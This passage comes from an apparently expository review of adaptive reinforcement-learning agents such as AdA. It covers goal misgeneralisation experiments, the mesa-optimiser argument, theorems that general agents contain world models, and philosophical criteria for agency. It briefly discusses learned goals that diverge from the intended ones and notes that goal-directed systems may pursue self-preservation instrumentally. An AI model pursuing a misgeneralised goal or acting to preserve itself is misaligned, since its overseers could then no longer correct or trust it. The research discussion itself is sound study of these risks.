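When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin, and more randomisation helped further. Varying the layouts alone had not had this effect, because running right led to the coin in every layout.

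The original agent's goal is less clear. Langosco and colleagues investigated it by making the end wall permeable. All 114 times that the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. The network also had a second output, which estimated future reward and guided the training of the output that chose the agent's actions. That estimate was highest just in front of the wall, and it didn't change noticeably when a coin was present. The agent's actions and its reward estimates were therefore directed at different things, neither of which was the coin. Moving right also hardly counts as a goal, since a simple habit would produce the same behaviour.

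In two other experiments, the agents' behavior looks more like the pursuit of an object. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In the other experiment, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening each one used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys, although half were useless.

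These agents had no memory, so they could not have noticed that their strategy had stopped working. One might expect an agent that learns from experience to correct itself.

### A partner that leads the wrong way

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a 3D world with obstacles, in an order that changes from episode to episode. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and it receives its past reward as an input. In training, a partner who knew the order was sometimes present and could disappear partway through the episode. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and carry on alone, which is in-context adaptation using the partner's behaviour as evidence.

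Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with a partner that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed the partner, collected repeated penalties, and did far worse than a random policy. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, reports that the agent repeats a wrong path even after the partner has gone. The result was worse because the agent could still learn from a demonstration, whereas it only got stuck when Shah and colleagues instead turned its view upside down.

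Shah and colleagues describe the agent as pursuing the goal of following its partner. Their definition requires only that the behaviour fits such a goal, not that the network represents one. The behaviour could be explained equally well by a false assumption. Partners in training always knew the correct order, so an agent that sought the correct order could have learned to treat every partner as reliable. The network trained on two biased coins had the same kind of problem, since it never inferred that a coin was fair. If the agent gives no weight to the possibility of a misleading partner, penalties won't lead it to infer that its partner is misleading.

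An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing the agent the correct order some other way while its partner goes the wrong way. If the agent follows its partner only to learn the order, it should then leave its partner.

### Variation in the features that matter

In each of these cases, training left the goal undetermined because some feature never varied, or varied too little. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the training levels was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in a test level. Langosco and colleagues found that more variation was needed in a maze where the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. They started with the cheese always in the top right corner during training and gradually enlarged the area where it could appear, but the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area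 was quite large.

Training can also lack variation in episode length. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased them and shields gave protection. When training episodes lasted 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was sensible. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced the grid without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

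An agent may also learn a substitute goal if few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and the two goals call for different behaviour in a share α of training levels. A policy that pursues the substitute loses at most α on average. If training stops once the average return is within ε of the best possible, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at that policy. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in one maze out of a thousand, an agent that always goes to the corner can be within 0.001 of the optimum.

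Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing levels by regret, the measure behind AdA's curriculum, to reduce goal misgeneralisation. An agent that always goes to the corner has high regret in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, so those mazes will dominate its training. They prove that a policy that nearly minimises its worst-case regret can't misgeneralise badly on any mix of levels from the same collection. In their grid-world experiments, domain randomisation produced goal misgeneralisation, and existing regret-based methods reduced it but did not always prevent it. The method also requires developers to be able to generate the informative levels and to have a correct reward in them. Shah and colleagues point out that developers can't anticipate every relevant feature, and that countless features of the world stay the same throughout any training.

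XLand's goals vary so much that a policy that ignored the stated goal would get little reward, so training favors policies that use the goal. But in every XLand task, AdA gets a positive reward signal exactly when its goal is satisfied. Training therefore can't distinguish a policy that tries to make the stated goal true from one that tries to bring about the reward signal it receives as an input. Giving AdA a false reward signal would help show which it does.

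### The argument that diverse tasks favour search

Goal misgeneralisation can happen in a network that only follows learned rules. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider a system that would have a goal in a stronger sense. They call a trained network a mesa-optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the network works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimiser, because it does not search for ways to do so.

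Hubinger and colleagues argue that diverse tasks make such a network more likely. Training can either tune good responses to every task in advance or produce a network that finds a good response when it meets a task. Tuning in advance takes more and more work as the number of different tasks grows, while a search procedure can serve for all of them. They express this with a simplified formula for the total effort that goes into each task:

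(P − f(x))/N + x

P is the total effort available in training, and N is the number of tasks, each of which is assumed to need an entirely different policy. x is the effort the network itself contributes in each task, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce a network that can contribute x. Effort is measured in bits, and each bit halves the number of policies still under consideration.

Suppose training can supply 1,000 bits, and a search procedure uses 200 of them but adds 5 bits to each task. With 10 tasks, training without search gives each task 100 bits, while training with search gives it 80 + 5 = 85. With 100 tasks, each task gets 10 bits without search and 8 + 5 = 13 with it. In this example, search is better when there are more than 40 tasks.

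A second argument is that a general method for solving mazes takes less information to describe than every turn through a long maze. If training favours simple networks, it may therefore produce the general method even when there is only one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expect memory to favour search, since it lets a network build on earlier calculations. A limit on computing time would favour ready-made responses. They considered the recurrent agents of Duan and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues the closest to mesa-optimisers among the research that existed in 2019.

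A weakness of the formula for these agents is that it counts any useful work the network does during a task, whether or not that work involves search. In the left-or-right example from earlier sections, the first trial shows which of two policies is correct. That is exactly one bit, and an agent can gain it by remembering where the reward was. The formula therefore supports the prediction that diverse tasks favour learning during a task, which the experiments have confirmed under the right conditions, but it gives no particular reason to expect search.

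Counting N also takes care, since rooms that differ only in wall colour count as one task here. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that N is vague and that the formula is only a sketch.

### A summary of the evidence and a learned response

Much of the same behaviour has a simpler explanation, in which training produces a process that summarises what has happened so far, such as the wins and losses on each arm of a bandit, and a fixed rule that turns the summary into an action. The training algorithm used reward to find the rule, but the trained agent does not have to compare possible futures or represent reward as a goal, even if it is Bayes-optimal.

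This account fits the memory states that Mikulik and colleagues examined and the shortcuts in Fang and Rajan's network. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* says of AdA's memory only that training gives it an implicit learning algorithm. Such an algorithm can update a summary without searching through plans.

The idea that an agent stores a separate response for each situation becomes less plausible as the number of possible situations grows. A network can't do this for every arrangement of boxes and walls in Sokoban, so it needs a general method. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method in a recurrent network that had learned Sokoban from reward, without a built-in model of the game. Parts of the network's memory, laid out like the game board, mark the direction in which a box or the agent will later move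 from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, which allows another route to form.

To check that the agent relied on these plans, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the relevant parts of its memory had carried over from the previous step. This cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent when they did the same to the other parts. Changing the stored directions changed the agent's action in 88 per cent of cases. The network had trained only on ten-by-ten boards, but strengthening the connections that extend paths let it solve a puzzle on a forty-by-forty board.

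This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues describe, since the network builds possible plans, drops those that fail and acts on what remains. The result shows that reward alone can produce planning in a network that nobody programmed to plan. However, the network's design helped, because its memory has the same layout as the board and it runs three rounds of computation before every move. The goal was also the same in every puzzle, so the network searched only for ways to reach it. To test the argument about diversity, researchers would have to train one copy of the network on a few kinds of puzzle and another on many, then compare the methods they learned.

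### A world model in every general agent

Planning requires predicting what actions will do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, whatever its design and training, must have learned a world model if it can reach a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals. They define a world model as an estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

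The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the probabilities never change.
- Every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.
- For all these goals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

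The proof relies on giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose that a stiff door opens on 70 per cent of pushes. The agent can aim for the door to open at most six times in ten pushes or more than six times, and it must commit to one goal with its first action. The first goal has a 35 per cent chance of success and the second 65 per cent, so a good agent picks the second. If the limit is seven instead of six, "at most seven" has a 62 per cent chance, so the agent picks that. An observer who sees the agent switch between six and seven can infer that the door opens on about 70 per cent of pushes. By repeating this for every state and action, the observer can build a complete world model without looking inside the agent.

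The error in each estimated probability P is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.22 when the agent can handle sequences of 11 sub-goals, and 0.07 when it can handle 101. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, although it may still know little about very rare events. Single-step goals do not require this accuracy. Richens and colleagues prove that even an agent that is optimal for those goals may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

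An experiment also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the last assumption, but the recovered models still had a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to reach longer goals.

In this theorem, the goals vary and the environment stays the same. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple goals in a fixed world could explain abilities that other theories attribute to scarce resources or a complex social life. They distinguish reaching new goals from adapting to changed environments, which is closer to what AdA does. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which requires more knowledge than reaching new goals does.

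AdA does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. It sees only part of its world. In Wrong Pair Disappears, a mistake can also remove objects until the next trial, so AdA can't reach some states from others within a trial.

### Extensions and tests from 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their world or act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, with each goal being a choice between only two sequences.

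The result for partly hidden worlds is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell. In the proof, the best policy makes one informed choice at the start and then moves at random until the goal is reached. Cifuentes notes that the result could fail with a time penalty, and that an agent whose goals concern only what it can observe may need no model of the underlying world. For example, if every state looks the same, such an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about how the states are connected.

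Real agents are also good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that where an agent performs badly, a false model of the world can explain its behaviour as well as the true one, so researchers can recover the true model only for the parts of the environment that the agent handles well.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) reports an experiment with agents that learn how much reward to expect from each action and have no built-in world model. One agent controlled a simulated two-joint arm and had trained on only four goals, each a position for the fingertip. The researchers extracted a fairly accurate world model from the agent's reward estimates and used it to train a new policy, which did nearly as well as possible on three test tasks. Across networks of different sizes, those that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation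 of −0.98 between reward and model error.

This supports the link between competence and world models but weakens the link with diversity, since four goals were enough. The agents differed in network size but had the same number of goals, so the correlation does not show what additional goals would contribute.

### From a world model to a goal

A world model does not show that an agent has goals of its own. The same knowledge of the stiff door helps an agent told to make it open at most six times and one told to make it open more than six times. Richens and colleagues take the goal as given and do not claim that the agent uses its model to plan.

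"General agents contain world models" presents recovering a world model as one of three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model, and the paper's method finds the world model from a policy and a goal. Behaviour in a single environment is generally not enough to identify a goal, because several goals can explain it. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that wanted the coin would have looked the same as one that only ran to the right, and Langosco and colleagues could tell them apart only by moving the coin.

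## Which criteria of agency the adaptive agents meet

In reinforcement learning, "agent" is only a name for whatever chooses the actions. Agency is a more demanding idea, and philosophers disagree about what it requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent in very general terms as a being with the capacity to act. On the standard view, acting requires intentions, but some beings that can't act intentionally seem to have agency too. Four accounts offer more specific criteria:

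- Under the intentional stance, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett set out in a 1987 book of that name, a system is an agent if it is useful to explain its behaviour as the pursuit of a goal.
- Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.
- Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure how far a system's observations shape its actions (plasticity) and how far its actions shape its observations (empowerment). They suggest that a system is an agent if both are above zero.
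- Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, require a system to mark itself off from its surroundings, to be an active source of what it does, and to follow norms of its own.

Four systems show how these accounts differ. The first is a thermostat that turns on a heater when a room is too cold. The second is a memoryless policy trained with domain randomisation, like the one Peng and colleagues trained to push a puck across tables of varying friction. The third is AdA, playing several trials of a task with hidden rules. The fourth is AdA with the same weights but with its memory wiped before each trial. This last case is a thought experiment modelled on the memory wipes of OpenAI's robot hand. None of the four accounts discusses AdA, so the verdicts on it come from applying the accounts to a new case.

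| System | Useful to describe as pursuing a goal | Changes its policy if its actions have different effects | Plasticity and empowerment | Individuality, own activity, own norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No, unless its designers count as part of the system | Both above zero | No |
| Memoryless policy | Yes, within an attempt | No, unless its training counts as part of the system | Both above zero | No |
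| AdA | Yes | Yes, within an episode | Both above zero, with plasticity from one trial to the next | No |
| AdA, memory wiped | Yes, within a trial | Only within a trial | Both above zero, but no plasticity from one trial to the next | No |

### When it is useful to speak of a goal

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) summarises Dennett's three ways of explaining what a system does: by its physical properties, by its design, or by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Dennett calls the third the intentional stance.

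Without the requirement of usefulness, this account would count everything as an agent. As Abel, Barreto and colleagues point out, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal, and a rock could be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Any behaviour is consistent with a reward of zero for every outcome, since no other behaviour would earn more.

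An observer who knows that a thermostat's goal is to keep the room at 20 degrees can predict that the heater will come on when someone opens a window. But the thermostat's switching rule supports the same prediction and is just as short. The puck policy has no such short rule, so knowing its goal helps an observer predict that it will push again if the puck stops before the target. A goal is even more useful for predicting AdA. In Wrong Pair Disappears, the task in which one pair of objects makes a black cube and another pair vanishes, an observer can expect AdA to avoid the vanishing pair once it has seen that pair vanish. This prediction fails if someone wipes AdA's memory between trials, although the goal still helps to predict its behaviour within each trial.

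A useful description can be wrong about the goal, as with the CoinRun agent that seemed to want the coin. Kenton and colleagues raise a related objection to a formal version of the stance, in which a system is an agent if an objective allows a shorter description of its behaviour. Because this version is based only on what the system actually does, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe could pass for an agent trying to stop the water. Their own account depends on whether the system would change if its circumstances were different, and the rock would not change if the pipe were wider.

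### If actions had different effects

Kenton and colleagues use the example of a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right leads to the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, going right succeeds with probability only 0.30, and a mouse that has learned about the change should go left.

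Two further checks show what the mouse is responding to. The mouse should stop responding to changes in the cheese's location if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. It should also stop responding to changes in the ice if its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, which would show that the cheese is its goal and reaching a square is only a means to it.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent because training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. The trained policy is "in general" not an agent, because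 it would change only if someone retrained it.

This is clearly true of the puck policy. If a wiring fault reversed the arm's sideways movements, the policy would respond to each observation with the same action as before. Domain randomisation makes such a policy tolerate many conditions, but it adjusted to them during training.

The same conclusion does not follow for AdA, even though its weights are frozen too. Let π(a | o, m) be the probability that a policy takes action a, given its current observation o and the contents of its memory m. Training fixes π in both cases. The puck policy has no memory, so it always maps observations to actions in the same way. AdA's memory changes with experience, so how it maps observations to actions in its second trial depends on what happened in the first.

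Whether AdA is an agent therefore depends on which of these counts as its policy. If the policy is the whole function π, no system with a fixed way of learning could be an agent, however much it learned. Kenton and colleagues' examples fit the other reading. They imagine placing the mouse in the grid repeatedly, so that it can adjust its rule to what happened in earlier rounds, and they treat a change to the ice as lasting through all the rounds. In an appendix, they analyse a bandit algorithm and classify the choice of arm as a decision and the payoff as its goal, because the payoff in one round affects the rule for choosing an arm in the next. The algorithm's code need not change between rounds, just as AdA's weights don't change between trials. If each trial counts as a round, AdA is an agent within an episode.

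If the effects of its actions change, the puck policy needs another training run to adjust, so all the responsiveness lies in the training process. AdA's training produced a policy that is itself responsive and may need only a few more trials to adjust.

The published results support this verdict but do not quite settle it. AdA improved over repeated trials of tasks with different rules, but the tasks also had different landscapes and goals, and some of the improvement may have come from better routes. A direct test would swap the two rules in Wrong Pair Disappears, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether AdA switches to the other pair in later trials. A control would give rewards regardless of what AdA does. If its choices still changed with the frequency of the rewards, part of its apparent responsiveness would be superstition. None of the AdA experiments described earlier includes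 this control.

A system can also be an agent with respect to some changes but not others. AdA is likely to adapt to new production rules like those it was trained on, but it might not adapt if someone reversed its controls. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can identify a decision from a single kind of change, but their proof that it identifies agents correctly assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every change. AdA does not always respond optimally, as its failure in Spacer Tool shows.

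When its memory is wiped between trials, AdA starts each one with the same rule, so across trials it is no more responsive than the puck policy. But within a trial, it can still try another pair of objects if combining the first two did nothing. Whether it counts as an agent depends on whether we count a whole trial or each attempt to combine objects as a single decision.

Kenton and colleagues accept this kind of dependence. What counts as a decision in their models depends on which variables the modeller includes, and a coarser choice can affect whether the procedure finds an agent. Even the thermostat could count as an agent this way. If its heater loses half its power, the thermostat will run it for longer. A modeller who treats the daily running time as the decision could conclude that the thermostat responds to the heater's power, although its switching rule hasn't changed.

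Some other formal accounts do not depend on how a system came about. The criterion in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs (2022)* is whether an observer can consistently interpret the finished machine's internal states as beliefs about a partly hidden world in which it acts. Such an interpretation would suit the networks of Mikulik and colleagues, whose memory states closely matched those of a Bayes-optimal agent. But even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way, with "actions" that exist only in the interpretation.

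### Influence in both directions

Abel, Bowling and colleagues measure influence in bits. The mutual information between two quantities is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Directed information extends this to two sequences, X and Y, that develop together:

I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁, …, Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁, …, Yᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the X values so far help to predict the next Y value, beyond what the earlier Y values already reveal. Abel, Bowling and colleagues generalise the formula so that the two sequences can come from different periods, written here as s and t:

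plasticity = maxₑ I(Oₛ → Aₜ)

empowerment = max_λ I(Aₛ → Oₜ)

O stands for observations and A for actions. The first maximum is over a chosen set of environments e, and the second is over a chosen set of agents λ. Neither maximum is needed for one agent in one environment. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity (2026)* uses the same definitions.

The left-or-right example from earlier sections shows how to calculate plasticity. Suppose the reward is equally likely to be on either side and the agent tries the left first. Finding out whether the reward is there gives the agent one bit of information, and an agent with a memory uses that bit to pick a side in the second trial. Its plasticity from the first trial's observation to the second trial's choice is therefore one bit. If its memory is wiped between the trials, its plasticity is zero.

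In a fully deterministic environment, plasticity is always zero, because the agent's actions already determine everything it will observe. The random placement of the reward therefore has to count as part of the environment here for plasticity to measure any adaptation.

All four systems have some plasticity and some empowerment. The thermostat has plasticity because the room's temperature determines when it turns on the heater, and empowerment because the heater changes the temperature. A heater on a timer would have no plasticity, since it follows its schedule whatever the temperature. Abel, Bowling and colleagues speculate that anything with both properties is an agent. They also prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If both are above zero for the thermostat, they are also above zero for the room, so the room would, oddly, be an agent too.

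Ranking systems by the sum of their plasticity and empowerment would also be a mistake. When both are measured over the same periods, the sum has an upper limit, so more plasticity can leave less room for empowerment. Abel, Bowling and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at one end, the light goes on and off at random and the lever does nothing, so the mouse gets the most new information but has no control. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the light.

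The measure is more useful for comparing one system with itself under different conditions, such as AdA with and without its memory, but the periods must be chosen carefully. If the second period covers an entire trial, plasticity can be above zero even after AdA's memory is wiped, because the same hidden rule affects what AdA sees, and therefore what it does later, in both trials. The measurement should stop at AdA's first choice in the second trial, before the rule has had any visible effect there. Plasticity also need not be useful. An agent that responds to every failure by doing something worse has high plasticity, which is why Run and Ding's test of adaptation also requires the change in behaviour to raise the return.

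Abel, Bowling and colleagues mention a variant that measures how much observations change an agent's policy instead of its actions. If "policy" means the rule from the current observation to the next action, the thermostat and the puck policy score zero on this variant and AdA scores above zero, which agrees with the result of Kenton and colleagues. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue that this choice of definition is arbitrary, because any policy can count as adaptive or fixed depending on which changes in behaviour one regards as meaningful. They are right that nothing in the system determines the choice, but once someone has made it, experiments can test whether AdA's rule changes between trials.

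### Norms of the system's own

The problem of the room that counts as an agent is one that Barandiaran and colleagues set out to avoid. They note that the physical interaction between a system and its environment is symmetrical, with each affecting the other:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

S is the state of the system and E that of the environment. An agent can in addition change some of the conditions p under which the two interact:

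Δp = H(S)

Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to bring about some changes itself, a condition they call interactional asymmetry. A person who dives off a cliff meets it because their own muscles start the fall, while a person who slips off does not, even though gravity dominates both motions and they look nearly the same. The agent need not supply the energy or be in control all the time, so a gliding bird also qualifies.

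A bacterium that swims towards food meets every condition for agency. It produces and repairs itself, it drives its own movement (asymmetry), and some outcomes are good or bad for its continued existence. Asymmetry alone is not enough. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from that person's own body, but they are not actions, because they do not follow any norm or goal of the person's. It is also not enough for a process to serve a system's norms. When a cat warms her kitten, she serves the kitten's need for warmth, but the cat is the one acting.

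To meet the condition of individuality, an agent must define its own boundary, as a cell does by producing its membrane. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that if a system were separate only because an observer drew a line around it, something would have to make the observer separate too, and a second observer would only repeat the problem. In their view, robots usually count as individuals only because their parts hold together mechanically or because people find them useful as a unit. Their definition does not require an agent to be alive, but its activity must help to sustain it.

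In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to language models. They conclude that a language model is not a product of its own activity, does not generate its own norms, and only partly meets the asymmetry condition, because it is not the origin and lasting source of its interactions. The same reasoning excludes AdA, and wiping its memory does not change how it does on any of the conditions. AdA may do somewhat better than a language model on asymmetry, since it acts at every step and can start an interaction by picking up an object. But its actions do not produce or maintain its network, and its norms come from a reward function that its designers wrote.

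Abel, Barreto and colleagues use a version of these conditions that is much easier to meet, because a system needs only some goal, not necessarily one of its own. Under this version, a thermostat can qualify as an agent if one chooses its boundary and goal suitably.

### The objection from self-maintenance

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues from biology that artificial systems are not proper agents. A living cell makes its own proteins and membranes. The proteins can fold properly only in the right internal chemistry, and the membrane and transporters that maintain this chemistry consist of parts the cell has made. Because these processes depend on one another, the cell has to keep working in order to exist. Jaeger takes this to be the source of the cell's first goal, staying alive. An algorithm has no such goal, because people can store, erase and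 reload it without affecting how it works, and its objectives always come from outside. Larger networks and more data would not change this, because algorithms lack the cell's kind of organisation.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, reach a similar conclusion but treat agency as a matter of degree. They define it as a system's capacity to maintain itself as an organised whole by regulating its interactions with its environment. On their map of natural and artificial systems, the artificial ones have high computational complexity but low agency, with a wide gap between them and animals. The map is conceptual and not based on independent measurements, so the gap follows largely from the definition.

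Solé and colleagues also offer a formula. Let V measure how far a system is from breaking down, and let J(π) be the expected total of V over some period if the system follows policy π. Its agency is then

𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|

or how much its choices matter to its survival. If V refers to the continued existence of AdA's network, nothing AdA does in XLand affects it, and its agency is zero with or without memory. But if V refers to the charge in a robot's battery, a robot that has to find its own charger scores above zero, although people built it and chose its objective. The formula is thus less strict than the requirement that a system's norms be its own. Solé and colleagues themselves name an early machine with a form of agency, the homeostat. This device from the early days of cybernetics rearranged its own connections at random whenever it left its stable range.

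The main reply to both arguments is that they concern a different property from the one the adaptation experiments test. Jaeger says that algorithms lack agency in the biological sense, but grants that they can have purposes and some autonomy. A system can maintain itself without flexibly controlling its behaviour to reach a goal, and vice versa. If something reversed the effect of a bacterium's swimming movements, the bacterium would probably keep making the same movements and end up further from its food. Only its descendants might evolve a different response, much as only further training could change the puck policy. The bacterium would still meet the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues but would fail the test of Kenton and colleagues in that respect, whereas AdA passes that test without meeting those conditions.

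This reply does not show that AdA has goals of its own. A defender of the self-maintenance view can argue that AdA fails only by its designers' standards, since nothing is at stake for AdA itself. The reply does not answer this objection, but the objection does not affect what AdA will do when the rules change.

The account of Kenton and colleagues is needed to predict whether a system will find another way to its goal when the usual one stops working, and to answer most questions of safety. They list self-preservation among the things a goal-directed system may pursue as a means to something else. A system could try to preserve itself for this reason even if its existence did not normally depend on its own activity.

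Jaeger concludes, more reassuringly, that an autonomous AI operating outside human control is extremely unlikely. This conclusion also depends on the premise that only self-maintaining systems can cope with problems nobody has defined for them. He contrasts the large world of organisms, where most problems are ill-defined, with the small world of algorithms, where nothing is hidden. This contrast only partly fits AdA, whose world is small but has hidden rules. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also small worlds with hidden rules, and language models playing them even had to find out what counts as winning.

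The self-maintenance view is more relevant to whether anything can be good or bad for a system itself. On that view, training AdA on more varied tasks could not make it an agent, no matter how quickly it then adapted, because the extra tasks would not change who sets its goals or what keeps its network in existence.

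## Whether varied environments produce agency: the argument from the experiments

AdA at least partly satisfies three of the four accounts of agency in the previous section, as long as it keeps its memory. Two separate questions are whether the variety of its training tasks caused this and whether variety would have the same effect elsewhere. Philosophers and biologists have debated similar questions about animals since the 1990s.

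### The environmental complexity thesis

The best-known proposal is the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, that "the function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity". He presents it in *Naturalism and teleology*, the first chapter of his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996). By complexity he means variety, so a complex environment is one that can be in many different states. In a later chapter, *Adaptive plasticity*, he considers an organism for which the right choice in one state is the wrong choice in another. Hidden variation, as in XLand 2.0, is a special case of this.

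The thesis is about what cognition is for. It does not imply that every complex environment produces cognition, just as wings being for flying does not imply that every animal that would benefit from flight has wings. It also assumes that an agent already exists and explains why thinking is useful to it.

A more speculative version of the idea applies to trained networks. Suppose a network learns to play video games. In simple games, fixed reactions are enough, such as jumping when a missile approaches. If the height of a jump varies between levels, the network can learn to test it and adjust its reactions. If many rules vary and combine, it can't store an adjustment for every combination, so it has to work out new ones as it plays. According to the argument, it needs its own standard of success to do this. Testing adjustments in the game is risky, so the network also benefits from an internal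 model where it can try them first. Planning then gradually replaces the fixed reactions because it copes better with new situations.

The experiments support the early part of this story. For example, OpenAI's robot hand adjusted to the size of the cube. The support for the step to an internal standard of success is much weaker. Most of the agents in these experiments receive their reward as an input, and a fixed rule for responding to rewards and penalties is enough to improve at a bandit problem. The XLand agents of 2021 are a better example because they had to recognise success without receiving the reward, but their training had prepared them to do that.

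### The argument and its weakest word

The case for saying that varied environments produce agency has four premises:

1. Agents trained on varied tasks came to adapt in context and to explore.
2. The variety of the tasks caused this.
3. Adaptation and exploration are a substantial part of agency.
4. What holds in these simulations holds in environments generally.

The conclusion is that varied environments produce a substantial part of agency. "Produce" suggests that variety is enough, but the second premise can be true even if variety is only one of several causes. Most of the evidence supports this weaker reading.

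The experiments also give stronger evidence of adaptation than of exploration. The networks that clearly gave up reward to gain information did so in small bandit problems, and AdA showed no sign of this. The first premise is therefore true of adaptation, but true of this kind of exploration only in simple settings.

### Variety and the other possible causes

A result supports variety as the cause only if it is more probable on that hypothesis than on a rival one. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

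odds after the result = odds before × P(result | variety) / P(result | rival)

AdA's improvement on held-out tasks does little to show which of its features mattered most. It had varied tasks, hidden rules, several trials per task, a long memory, a large network and a curriculum, and we would expect it to succeed whichever of these mattered most. For example, if a result has a 90 per cent chance under one hypothesis and an 80 per cent chance under another, it multiplies the odds in favour of the first by only 1.125, however impressive the result is.

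Experiments that vary one factor at a time are more informative. The table compares their results with what one would expect if varied environments alone were enough to produce agency.

| Result | Likely if variety alone is enough? | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Some of Lange and Sprekeler's networks always chose the certain arm, although every episode had a new payoff | No | Learning has to pay within an episode |
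| With equal amounts of data, networks trained on 10,000 AnyMDP tasks learned new ones far better than networks trained on 100 | Yes | Variety |
| Agents in Alchemy made little use of hidden rules that changed every episode | No | Training can settle on a fixed strategy |
| Agents adapted much less well when XLand tasks were drawn uniformly from the pool | No | Curriculum |
| A plain recurrent network failed to adapt in XLand | No | Type of memory |
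| GPT-6 Astra did much better in ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its reasoning | No bearing, since the weights were the same | Memory during the test |

The AnyMDP experiment is the best evidence for variety, because the amount of data and the kind of network stayed the same. But it shows an effect on one thing in particular, which is whether a network can learn new tasks or only recognise old ones. A network trained on just two biased coins already adapts perfectly to either of them. Variety is therefore unnecessary for adaptation to familiar tasks, and very important for adaptation to unfamiliar ones. (Since the AnyMDP networks learned from a teacher, this does not extend to exploration.)

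All the variation in AnyMDP was hidden, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hidden variety from that of variety in general. Two other results favour hidden variety as the explanation. When Gibson and colleagues fed the identity of the current task into their network, it needed about ten times as many tasks to generalise. The LatentGym agents transferred less robustly when they were shown the correct answer after each game in training. Both results would be surprising if only the number of tasks mattered. More variety can even hurt performance, as it did for the Banyan agents that levelled off on new sets of tasks, although those agents learned by updating their weights.

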